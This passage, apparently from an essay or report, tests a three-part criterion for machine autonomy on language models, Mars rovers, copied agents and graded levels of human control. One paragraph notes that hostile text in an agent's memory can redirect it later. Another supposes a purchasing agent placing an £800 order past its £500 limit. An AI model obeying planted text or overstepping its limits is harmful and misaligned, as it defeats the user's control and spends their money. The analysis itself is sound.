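If these writers are right, people and machines differ in where their learning mechanisms came from. That difference matters for self-government but has little to do with whether a system learns. An evaluator who fails a machine on the learning condition because its learning mechanism is fixed should also fail people for the same reason.

Hew describes a way to escape his criterion. If a system could rewrite the mechanism that supplies its own rules, one of its chains would loop without ever reaching a human. He judged this to be beyond foreseeable technology. A coding agent that can edit the program used to train it would now come close, provided that the retrained version counts as the same system. Taken literally, the criterion requires only one endless chain, so the agent would escape it after a trivial edit. In his conclusion, however, Hew looks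 for changes that erase the original rules and mechanisms altogether. It is also unclear how much change the revision reading requires. If any change to the way of learning is enough, a program that adjusts how much weight it gives to new data will pass, but if nothing of the original mechanism may remain, people will probably fail.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers train it by adjusting numbers called weights, and they normally stop adjusting them before release. Whether the released system learns depends largely on whether the evaluator counts only the model as the system or, as Abel and colleagues allow, also includes its memory and tools.

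A model with fixed weights and no record of earlier requests fails all four readings. Two copies with different histories will give the same range of answers to the same question. This assumes that observation starts at release, so training counts as part of the design. If observation starts before training, past input has shaped almost everything the model does. Training of that kind would still not satisfy *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning*, which says that a network trained on historical data will probably fail the test of true autonomy.

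#### Within a conversation

During a conversation, the software normally gives the model the earlier messages along with the latest one. Suppose a user asks only one of two copies to use metric units, then asks both for the height of Mount Everest. If one answers in metres and the other in feet, the system passes the two-copy test, but only if s is the latest message and h is the rest of the conversation. An evaluator who counts the whole conversation as the present input has no history to vary and will conclude that the model doesn't learn. When judging a chat assistant, it makes more sense to treat earlier messages as history, because the user sees them that way.

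To apply the improvement reading, a tester could invent a code, give one copy of the model ten worked examples and another copy ten irrelevant messages, and ask both to decode new words. For the override reading, the tester needs evidence that conflicts with the model's training. For example, if a programming tool has changed since the model was trained, the tester can see whether the model responds to the error messages or keeps using the old commands. Even if it adapts, it will go back to the old commands in a new conversation. Whether such short-lived learning is enough is partly a question about persistence, as it is with people who cannot form new memories.

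#### Stored memory and continual training

Some systems save notes and give them to the model in later conversations. If the notes are part of the system, a saved preference is enough for the history reading. The improvement reading requires more, because accumulated notes may be useless or even harmful. The tester should compare the system's scores with and without the notes. Notes can override the model's training on the points they cover, but the weights still determine how the model interprets the notes.

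In continual training, developers keep adjusting the weights with data from the model's use. This can change behaviour in situations that no note mentions, so experience has more scope to outweigh the original design. New training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, so tests should include old tasks as well as new ones. If employees choose the data and start each round of training, the system that learns is the model together with those employees, rather than the model alone.

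The table assumes that observation starts at release and that the conversation, the notes or the training process is part of the system.

| Arrangement | History | Improvement | Override | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, nothing carried over | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed weights, one conversation | Yes | If examples raise its scores | On some points, until the conversation ends | No |
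| Fixed weights and saved notes | Yes | If the notes raise its scores | On the points that the notes cover | Only if it can rewrite its rules for taking notes |
| Continual training | Yes | If training raises its scores | Possible across many tasks | Only if it can change the training program |

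## Judging whether the system persists over time

A coding assistant that adapts to a user's tools but loses everything when the conversation ends has learned something. Whether it has persisted is less clear, because that depends on what has to last.

| Reading | What has to last | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A process that keeps running | Logs show that it ran throughout the period and kept responding to its surroundings |
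| Carry-over | Stored state that the system takes from one task to the next | After a restart, its behaviour depends on what happened before |
| Self-maintenance | A system that keeps itself in working order | Its own activity repairs damage, and it falls apart if that activity stops |
| Same-agent | One and the same agent, through changes of memory, software or hardware | Records link the earlier agent to the later one, which still acts on the earlier one's commitments |

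These readings can't be ranked from lenient to strict. For example, a program that watches a server and saves nothing runs continuously but carries nothing over. A tax program that runs once a year carries over last year's figures, even though it doesn't run in between.

### Running and interacting

Franklin and Graesser describe a temporally continuous agent as "a continuously running process". The payroll program in their example doesn't qualify because it is idle between runs. They also argue that the task doesn't determine whether a program is an agent, since a spell checker might be one if it watches the writer type and corrects errors as they appear, but typically isn't if the writer has to call it up.

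"Continuously" must allow for pauses, because Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy, a program that looks after a computer's files, as an agent even though one of its parts puts it to sleep when the computer is busy. Sumpy's own rules determine when it stops, whereas the payroll program waits for a call from outside. A payroll program with a built-in monthly timer is harder to classify, because the timer runs all month but the part that calculates the wages doesn't. The answer depends on whether the evaluator treats the two parts as one system.

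Requiring only that a process keep running is too weak a test of persistence. A background program could pass it by waiting years for a printer that nobody ever connects. Franklin and Graesser also require that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. A tester can check this by running the system twice in the same surroundings, blocking its outputs the second time, and comparing what it senses in the two runs. A thermostat passes because the temperature it senses stays low with the heater disconnected.

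Franklin and Graesser's conclusion that a payroll program fails this test is open to question, because the program's output can indirectly affect its later input. Employees who weren't paid would stop coming to work, and their absences would appear in the next month's timesheets. An evaluator has to decide how indirect an effect can be and still count.

The roboticist Randall Beer combined duration and feedback in a single requirement. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, quote his 1995 definition, in which an autonomous agent is in "continuous long-term interaction with the environment in which it is situated". Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models the agent and its environment as two coupled systems that are in general jointly responsible for what the agent does. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment,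 the simplest version is:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

S and E each change at a rate that depends on both states. For the program waiting for a printer, S barely affects how E changes, so there is hardly any interaction. A boulder in a stream satisfies both equations, because the water wears it down and it diverts the water. Beer's definition still excludes the boulder, because it also requires an agent to be designed to satisfy goals by its own actions.

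The definition doesn't specify how long "long-term" is. A reasonable minimum is the time it takes for the effects of a system's actions to reach it as new input. This is a few minutes for a thermostat and at least a season for a program that plans a farm's planting.

Requiring much more than this would exclude agents that act with a good deal of independence. Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report, works for six hours without further instructions, fixes the bug and is then deleted. It carries nothing over to another task, yet during those six hours it may have needed less supervision than a program that has been running for years. Franklin and Graesser describe a similar case, in which several scheduling agents gather to arrange a meeting for their users and then disperse, perhaps never to form the same group again. The group behaves intelligently, but because it doesn't persist, they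 deny that it is an agent. They add that one could treat all the scheduling agents at a site as one lasting agent, but only by stretching what it means to sense, to act and to have an agenda.

### Carrying state from one task to the next

Because every process has state, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes it from memory, which is lasting state that matters for an agent's later decisions, commitments and identity. If a program notes that it has promised a customer a refund and later pays because of that note, the note is memory, whereas a log file that the program never reads is only state.

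One way to test persistence separately from learning is to have the system make a commitment, such as sending a report on Friday, then shut it down and restart it. If the report arrives on time, something has persisted, whether or not the system has improved at writing reports. A payroll program that uses the tax deducted so far this year to calculate the next deduction also passes, even though it is idle for most of the month.

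*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) is more doubtful about language models. It points out that the models themselves are stateless, and describes added memory as an attempt to "simulate" the retention of state. That is right if the system is the model alone, but a system that includes the stored notes retains state in the ordinary sense, as an office does by keeping files.

The paper's other concern doesn't depend on the boundary. A language model's output is partly random and sensitive to wording, so the same question with the same notes can produce answers that don't seem to come from a single agent. A tester should therefore repeat the Friday test many times with slightly different wording. An agent that keeps its promise in 55 out of 100 runs can hardly be said to have kept the commitment, even though it still has the note.

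Stored state may also come from someone else. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* warns that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long after the agent came across it. Under the carry-over reading, such text persists just as much as the agent's original goals.

### Self-maintenance

The self-maintenance reading comes from theoretical biology. In the 1970s, the biologist Francisco Varela and his colleagues described a living cell as a network of processes that continually produces itself. Varela later extended the idea to all autonomous systems, living or not. In his account, a system's processes depend on one another to continue, and together they make the system a distinct unit. Froese and colleagues call this constitutive autonomy, as opposed to behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings.

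In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned the idea into a definition of an agent. The system must be a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. A process cut off from the rest would tend to run down. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals the reactions need. Sugar outside the cell also feeds the reactions, but it doesn't depend on the cell, so it belongs to the environment. The system must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep it going, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food.

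A robot vacuum cleaner that recharges itself seems to come close to meeting the persistence criterion, because some of its processes depend on and enable one another. Its software runs on battery power, the robot has to find its dock to recharge the battery, and it uses the software to find the dock. But most of the robot, including its motors, chips and casing, is outside this loop. These parts came from a factory and would still be there if someone switched the robot off for a year, whereas a cell would fall apart if its reactions stopped for good.

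In 1974, Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described machines whose existence as units has nothing to do with their operation as "by constitution non-autonomous". In 2007, Froese and colleagues wrote that anyone who accepts the self-maintenance view must also consider all robots of the time, and most, if not all, artificial agents, non-autonomous. Newer software doesn't obviously change this. A program that restarts itself after a crash or moves to another server repairs one part of the system, but people still make the chips and supply the electricity.

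Froese and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether self-maintenance comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either produces itself or doesn't. The philosopher Mark Bickhard held that a system is autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence. The vacuum cleaner doesn't meet Varela's standard, but it is autonomous to some degree by Bickhard's because recharging keeps it working longer.

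One argument for the stricter view comes from Barandiaran and colleagues, who quote the philosopher Hans Jonas. An artifact has an identity only because people remember it and treat it as the same thing. If an agent's identity always depended on an observer, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a genuine agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings.

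The regress shows that some things must have an identity without an observer, but not that every agent must. It would stop at the first living observer, who could then treat a robot as one lasting thing. The self-maintenance reading is therefore too strict a test of what engineers call autonomy, since it excludes nearly everything they build. It is more relevant to self-government, because on this view a cell has something at stake even if nobody is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity could maintain themselves too, and that robots might one day be agents in this way without being alive. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of cells, up to human autonomy.

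### People with severe memory loss

If autonomy required continuous memory or a sense of one's own history, some people would lose it. Philosophers have debated this requirement in cases of dementia, where doctors and families need to know which of a patient's wishes to respect.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) argues in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to a coherent sense of character and conviction, so it depends on a person's ability to see decisions as part of an overall life. He rejects the idea that we respect people's choices because they know their own interests best, since we let people smoke even when they would prefer not to and believe it is bad for them. On his view, a mildly demented person whose choices are fairly stable and fit the life they have led keeps the right to autonomy, but a seriously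 demented person has lost it, however firmly they express each wish.

Dworkin also believed that a person survives even the most serious dementia as the same person. On his view, someone can persist and still lose their autonomy, because they can no longer direct their life as a whole. Other philosophers hold that identity requires psychological continuity, such as connections of memory and personality. They would say that the earlier person no longer exists after severe dementia. On the same-agent reading, the two sides therefore disagree about whether the same patient has persisted.

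Dworkin's position also gives past decisions authority over present wishes. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. An accident then leaves the man temporarily deranged, and he demands one. Dworkin thinks giving it to him would violate his autonomy if he would be appalled once he recovered. But if the man asked for the transfusion while competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should agree, even if they were sure he would regret it the next day.

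In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form "critical interests", which are interests in seeing what one values come about, such as a child's success, rather than in having pleasant experiences. She later explains in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities: having genuine values and acting on them in a complicated world. A patient with Alzheimer's disease may keep the first ability but lose the second. She may still care about her family or believe in helping others, but have such a poor short-term memory that she can't work out what to do about it.

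Jaworska thinks the capacity to value matters most, and that other people can help the patient act on her own values. According to Oxford University Press's study questions on her paper, she claims that valuing doesn't require a conception of one's life as a whole. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires even less. According to the encyclopedia entry, she thinks the ability to make choices and exercise one's will already deserves the protection we give to autonomy.

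Dworkin and Jaworska disagree partly about whether autonomy means having values or being able to run one's life by them. Jaworska argues more convincingly that autonomy doesn't require a grasp of one's whole life. A woman who wants to go on living because she loves her daughter has a reason of her own, even if she can't recall most of the years they have spent together. This example doesn't make it easier for a machine to qualify as autonomous, because storing the sentence "family matters" doesn't show that a program values anything.

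### Recalling an identity and acting on it

Neurological cases have also influenced the design of software agents. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues that human identity survives brain damage because it doesn't depend on one kind of memory, whereas current agents keep theirs in a single store. The paper describes a program, SOUL.PY, that separates an agent's identity from its memories, and proposes further supports for identity, such as memory for procedures and relationships. A tester could check whether such a design works by deleting the main memory and seeing which commitments the agent still keeps.

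Asking the agent about itself is a poor substitute for watching what it does. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why with a point from logic. Suppose that a purchasing agent has a goal, to buy office chairs, and a rule, to spend no more than £500. The goal is in the text that the model is working from at one step, and the rule is in that text at another. Over the whole session, both have been present. But it doesn't follow that there was any step at which both were present together:

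(at some step, goal) and (at some step, rule) does not imply (at some step, goal and rule).

The agent could therefore state its spending limit when asked and still place an £800 order at a step when only the goal was present. Adding memory may not solve the problem, because a retrieval system can also return competing fragments. A better test would be to offer the agent a good set of chairs for £800 and see whether it buys them.

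### Copying a program

Suppose a research assistant program runs on server A with 500 saved notes. On Monday, an engineer copies the program and its notes to server B and leaves both running. By Friday, the copy on A has added 40 notes about chemistry, and the copy on B has added 60 about law. The engineer then deletes everything on A.

On the process reading, the process that was running before Monday has ended, and the one on B has persisted only since Monday. On the carry-over reading, all 500 original notes and the 60 about law persist, and only the 40 about chemistry are gone. If the engineer had moved those 40 to B first, all the stored state would have survived, although the process on A would still have ended. On the self-maintenance reading, neither copy persists in the required sense, because the engineer and the servers keep both going. A dividing bacterium would be different,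 because each of the two cells would maintain itself and one could die while the other lived.

The same-agent reading has trouble with the copying even before the deletion. If the programs on A and B are both the original agent, then they are one agent. But by Friday they have different notes, and on Saturday only one of them exists. So at most one can be the original, and on Monday their memories gave no reason to prefer either. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* treats the question of which copy is the original as a problem that comes with giving agents memory.

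*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) answers this question by lineage. Even if two copies have identical memories and answer questions about their identity in the same way, only the one with authority to continue counts as the agent's continuation. By this rule, if the engineer authorised B as the successor, the agent survived Friday. If the authority stayed with A, the agent ended on Friday, even though a program with all 500 of its original notes is still running. An agent can also survive a change of language model under this rule, as long as it keeps its authority and the stored material that carries its identity.

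This is a workable rule for deciding which copy may use a bank account or carry out a contract. It makes the agent's identity depend on what people have authorised, which is close to what Jonas said about artifacts. An evaluator should look for an authorisation that dates from before the deletion. If a company could name B as the successor on Saturday, whether the agent had survived Friday would depend on a later decision, and the company could wait to see whether the agent's contracts were worth more than its debts.

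## Judging whether the system operates without human control

The company in that last case could decide whether its agent had survived, even if nobody there told the agent what to do while it worked. Whether such an agent operates "without human control" depends on which kind of control has to be missing. The phrase can mean at least five things:

| Reading | What has to be missing |
|---|---|
| Steering | A person who directs the system step by step as it acts |
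| Supervision | A person who checks on its work |
| Intervention | A person who is able to stop or redirect it |
| Authority | A person who is entitled to decide what it pursues |
| Origin | A person who designed it or set its goals |

The readings tend to get stricter from top to bottom, but not always. A thief may be able to stop a delivery robot without having authority over it. The owners of a space probe that has lost radio contact still have authority over it but can't intervene.

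Official definitions differ just as much. *Autonomous systems*, a reference page from the Bavarian research institute bidt, quotes two. A machinery law calls a mobile machine autonomous if it can keep up its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, requires a system to be able to change its own goal or intended area of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A driverless tractor that safely ploughs the field its farmer has chosen could meet the law's definition, but it would meet the standard's only if it could also change its own goal or intended use. Wooldridge and Jennings's wording, which excludes only "direct" intervention, is closer to the law's.

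### A rover on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover meets the criterion on the steering reading but not on the other four. Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, which runs the rover, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. If the rover photographed a dangerous rock, an engineer's command to stop would arrive at least 25 minutes later. At the average speed of its longest drive, which covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), the rover would travel about 39 metres in that time.

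The rover therefore has to avoid the rock itself. Its software looks as far as 15 metres ahead, compares possible paths and steers the wheels. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the rover's journey has relied on autonomous driving.

People still control the rover in every other way. Engineers plan its activities each day and study its status data before they plan a route, so it doesn't meet the criterion on the supervision reading. They can redirect it by sending a new plan, and they mark areas that it must stay inside or keep out of. Scientists choose its destinations, as Semafor's *Mars rover reaches new milestone* (2025) notes, and JPL built it. The judgment also depends on the period of observation, since people check the rover's work repeatedly over a month but can't check it in time to affect it during a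 single drive.

In December 2025, the rover made two drives along routes that AI models on Earth had planned. The models chose the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose these and usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. The rover itself was no more independent than before, because it still followed a route from Earth. The rover and the models together were more independent than the rover alone, since they chose the route as well as steering along it. But engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

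Writers can therefore agree on the facts about Mars rovers but disagree about how autonomous they are. Stahl called Pathfinder highly autonomous, whereas *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) uses a Mars rover as an example of tight control by engineers. The paper separates two senses of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is managing without outside help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A rover can be highly self-sufficient but have little self-directedness.

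One way to avoid the confusion is to name the task and the other party. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) describes a formula from earlier work by Castelfranchi and Falcone, in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y with respect to goal B. For example, the Mars rover Perseverance is autonomous from its engineers in getting around a rock, but not in deciding where to look for samples.

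An evaluator should specify the task before testing, because almost any machine looks independent if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars. Some of the cars could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only partly autonomous at the race.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

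Independence also comes in degrees. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Fully autonomous machines for this work were out of reach, so they looked at ways for a person and a computer to share it. Later writers usually give their ten levels in a shortened form:

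1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
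8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person chooses or approves it. At level 6, the computer goes ahead if the person does nothing, and from level 7 the person can no longer veto the action in advance. The levels therefore grade steering, supervision and, to some extent, the power to intervene, but not authority or origin. Johnson and colleagues point out that the scheme assumes a human supervisor who starts the activity, so someone has already decided what the computer should work on.

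Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz argue in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that levels of autonomy describe who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting what a machine does, assuming it is able to do it. A bad chess program that plays without approval is therefore at a higher level than a brilliant one whose owner must approve each move.

The original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", so each level applies to one decision, not to a whole machine. A travel program might suggest one flight and wait for approval (level 5), but choose the seat itself and tell the customer afterwards (level 7). An average of level 6 would describe neither decision. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

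Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher level always means more autonomy. If the travel program shows a customer three of forty flights, and the customer can't find out about the rest, the program has made most of the choice even though it is only at level 3. They also describe a machine at about level 6 that finds the options, selects one and carries it out, but only at a person's request and with the person's approval. The machine can do all the work, so it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, and a rating of six out of ten shows neither fact.

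### From operator to observer

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade whole agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Full control of the work |
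| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice, preferences and general direction | Can pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off important actions | Can refuse approval |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | Can only switch the agent off |

Suppose a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user decides to look for reports, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent draws up a plan, revises it when the user objects, and asks which topics to explore further. At level 4, it shows the user the plan without inviting comments and asks only for things like a password or approval of the report's format. At level 5, it returns with a finished report. Feng and colleagues use the same agent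 at all five levels, with the same model and tools, to show that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is and that autonomy doesn't simply follow from ability.

Autonomy is distinct from agency, defined here as the capacity to act intentionally, with "intention" used loosely enough to apply to software. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Giving an agent another tool therefore doesn't make it more autonomous, though it may make its autonomy matter more.

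The test that Feng and colleagues propose doesn't quite match their definition, because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well, while the definition concerns how much user involvement the agent's design allows. A tester first runs the agent without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the tester allows more and more user involvement until it does. If a developer designed an agent to work alone, and it never asked for anything but got half its tasks wrong, it would be highly autonomous by the definition. Yet it would fail the first round of the test and end up at a lower level.

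In this scheme, the user can be another AI agent, which leaves a gap in the independence condition. If one program dictates every step a second program takes, the second operates without *human* control, at least on the steering reading, but it is no more independent than if a person were giving the orders. Wooldridge and Jennings avoided this problem by excluding intervention by "humans or others". An evaluator can avoid it by treating both programs as one system or by counting the first program as a controller.

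### Autonomy as the absence of retained authority

For Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, how often a person steps in doesn't decide whether an agent is autonomous. What decides it is whether anyone holds a mandate over the agent, which is a record of what it may do on that person's behalf. The person creates the mandate and can revoke it. If J stands for the mandate in force at a given time, then:

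- the agent is autonomous if J = ∅ (there is no mandate);
- the agent is delegated if J ≠ ∅ (there is one).

On this account, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives. Ferreira grants that such a car may be self-sufficient, but he treats that as a different property. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is also delegated. An agent can be autonomous even if someone gave it its goals, as long as that person has given up authority over how it pursues them. It may still have an owner who can shut it down, because owning a machine is different from having it act on one's behalf.

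Ferreira would therefore judge some agents differently from Feng's group. An agent that turns a user's request into a finished report without further input is at Feng's highest level. Ferreira would class it as delegated, since it works for someone who can stop it. An agent that nobody had authorised but that often asked strangers for advice could be autonomous in Ferreira's view, although it would score low on a scale that measures autonomy by human involvement.

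Ferreira's definition is useful for questions of responsibility because it directs attention to whoever gave the agent its task, even if that person was asleep when something went wrong. It is a very demanding reading of "operates without human control", because people usually build agents to do things for them. It can also be hard to apply. Ferreira gives a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an example of an autonomous agent. But if its developers can still replace the goal of winning, they seem to have kept the kind of authority that he says makes an agent delegated.

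Companies that sell agents use a less demanding standard. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Under this definition, the agent carries out the task independently, but someone else decides what the task is. Anthropic's definition also gives the model control over *how* it accomplishes tasks, but doesn't specify who chooses them.

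### How long a robot can be left alone

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use a more practical measure of a robot's autonomy, called neglect time. This is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. One of their examples is a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. If it usually takes 50 minutes to meet one, its neglect time is about 50 minutes.

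To find out how much of a person's time the robot takes up, write NT for the neglect time and IE for the interaction effort, which here is the time it takes to give the robot new instructions. The share of time that the person has free is

free time = 1 − IE / (IE + NT).

If a robot works alone for 50 minutes in each hour and needs attention for the other 10, it works alone for 1 − 10/60, or about 0.83, of the time. Its "fan-out", the number of such robots one person could in theory look after, is 60/10 = 6. In practice, the number would probably be lower because switching between robots also takes effort.

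The figure can change for reasons that have little to do with independence:

- **Speed:** at half the speed, the robot takes 100 minutes to reach an obstacle, and the free time rises to 100/110, or 0.91. The robot is no more capable and gets less done.
- **Trust:** a nervous user who steps in after 20 minutes lowers the free time to 20/30, or 0.67, with exactly the same robot.
- **Instructions:** a cleverer robot might run for 100 minutes but need instructions in formal logic that take 40 minutes to write. Its neglect time has doubled, but the free time has fallen to 100/140, or 0.71.
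- **Surroundings:** with more obstacles, the robot stops sooner.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) calls neglect tolerance a key metric for the autonomy of automated vehicles. Neglect tolerance is most informative about supervision because it measures how much attention a system needs for a particular task. It doesn't show whether anyone could stop the system while it runs unattended or who decided what it should do.

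### Automation and autonomy

On its most lenient readings, the independence condition is too weak. Nobody steers a toaster or has to watch it once the bread is in, and a wind-up toy crosses the floor by itself. Hardly anyone would call either autonomous, so engineers usually distinguish autonomy from automation.

Goodrich and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy by whether a machine responds to what is happening. Automation roughly means that a machine carries out a fixed pattern of actions whether or not they have the desired effect. An ordinary toaster heats every kind of bread for the same time, even if one kind burns. A toaster that sensed how brown the bread was and stopped at the right moment would be a step towards autonomy. A clothes dryer with a moisture sensor can fall into either category, because it adjusts its own heat unless someone switches it to a fixed setting.

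NASA's slide deck *Autonomous Systems* (2018) distinguishes automation from autonomy by where a system's direction comes from. Automation needs command and control, such as preplanned instructions. Autonomy is the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and it requires self-directedness and self-sufficiency. In a taxonomy of its autonomous systems, NASA adds that autonomy often uses automation as a building block.

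The two ways of judging whether a system operates without human control can give different answers. A thermostat responds to the temperature, so it does more than repeat a fixed pattern of actions, but it follows a setting that somebody else chose. Ferreira treats the setting as a minimal mandate. Goodrich and colleagues call the thermostat autonomous in one respect. They define a robot's "fulfillment" as the number of ways it can succeed at its task divided by the number of ways it can behave. A thermostat with a powerful enough air conditioner always cools the room in time, so it scores 1, the highest possible value, and doesn't need human help, though it can do very little else.

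Unpredictability doesn't make an automated system autonomous either. Sanchis built a program that moved between computers on a network and collected the names of logged-in users. One part of the program chose how to travel by fixed rules, and another part could override that choice at random. The random part was meant to protect the program from outside commands. Randomness does make the program harder for a user to control, but it doesn't give the program control over itself. Sanchis accepts that an agent with only the random part wouldn't be autonomous, because its behaviour would be chaotic.

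An evaluator who wants to exclude toasters can also require the system to pursue a goal and adjust its actions to the results. This requirement is sensible, but it goes beyond operation without human control, since a machine can operate that way and still do its job badly. The three-part criterion already excludes an ordinary toaster, because a toaster doesn't learn from experience.

### Supervised workers and designed machines

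The stricter readings are too strong because they exclude people we call autonomous. A nurse practitioner may examine patients and choose treatments while a doctor reviews some of her decisions. Her employer can overrule her, move her to another clinic or dismiss her. She is therefore not autonomous under the supervision, intervention or authority readings, yet people say such jobs offer a good deal of autonomy. Goodrich and colleagues mention that writers on nursing distinguish levels of autonomy.

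Part of a clinician's autonomy is how much she may decide between reviews. A supervisor who checks her results once a month leaves her more to decide than one who approves each prescription. For machines too, recording what the supervisor checks and how often is more informative than recording only that there is a supervisor.

Requiring total control over oneself is also too strict. In objecting to Wooldridge and Jennings's definition, Sanchis points out that even people don't fully control their actions and internal states, though nobody can seriously deny that they are at least partly autonomous.

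On the origin reading, nothing that people build can be independent, so no artificial agent could ever meet all three conditions. The three-part criterion would then be trivially true, just as "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns.

A more moderate version of the criterion depends on how much of a system's behaviour its designers specified. Michael Wheeler, in a handbook chapter called *Autonomy*, discusses the philosopher Margaret Boden's idea that an agent is more autonomous the more it generates the mechanisms behind its own behaviour. Wheeler illustrates this with a computer simulation of flocking birds, in which each bird follows three rules: don't get too close to the others, don't get too far away, and match their speed. The programmer wrote these rules but none for the flock as a whole, which still forms and can steer around obstacles. Wheeler adds that this kind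 of self-organisation can't be enough for autonomy, since slime moulds and some chemical reactions show it too. Still, this version can distinguish between designed systems by how much of their behaviour their designers specified.

### Power that nobody uses

Suppose a driving instructor has his own brake pedal but never touches it during a lesson. It seems natural to say both that the learner drove the car herself and that she wasn't driving independently. It is similarly unclear whether a robotaxi operates without human control when staff are on call but don't intervene.

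One argument for counting the unused pedal as control is that a machine can control something without acting on it. A thermostat that never switches the heating on during a mild afternoon is still controlling the temperature, because it would have acted if the room had got colder. The instructor controls the car in the same sense if he is watching the road and would brake when necessary, since the learner can do only what the instructor is prepared to allow. Ferreira's definition also counts unused power, because it treats a car whose owner can override the trip as delegated even if the owner sleeps all the way.

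However, an unused power over an agent doesn't always amount to control, or hardly anyone would be autonomous. A police officer could stop almost any pedestrian, but people walking to work are not under police control. Feng and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous even though its user has an emergency off-switch, and Ferreira says that the power to shut an agent down isn't a mandate over it. An agent may also remain autonomous when someone does influence it. Wheeler cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that one can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by arranging its surroundings so that it chooses to act predictably. A shopkeeper who puts umbrellas by the door on a wet day affects what customers buy, but they still decide for themselves.

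The two sides are thinking of different kinds of power. The instructor watches what the learner does, can act in time and would act if he disliked what he saw. The police officer isn't following the pedestrian and has no view about which street she should take. Someone who hasn't used their power to intervene therefore still controls a task when they are paying attention to it, can step in soon enough to change the result and are willing to do so. An off-switch in a locked cupboard doesn't give anyone this kind of control unless they first get the key.

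An evaluator can test for human control by asking what would have happened if the system had done something unwelcome. Suppose an agent sends its user 200 requests for approval in a day, and the user approves them all without reading them. Feng and colleagues worry about this sort of rubber-stamping. The user would have approved a harmful request too, and so has less control over the agent than a driving instructor has over a learner's car.

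## Whether meeting all three conditions is enough for autonomy

Before looking for counterexamples to the three-part criterion, it helps to know how far a system can meet one condition without meeting the others.

### How the conditions depend on each other

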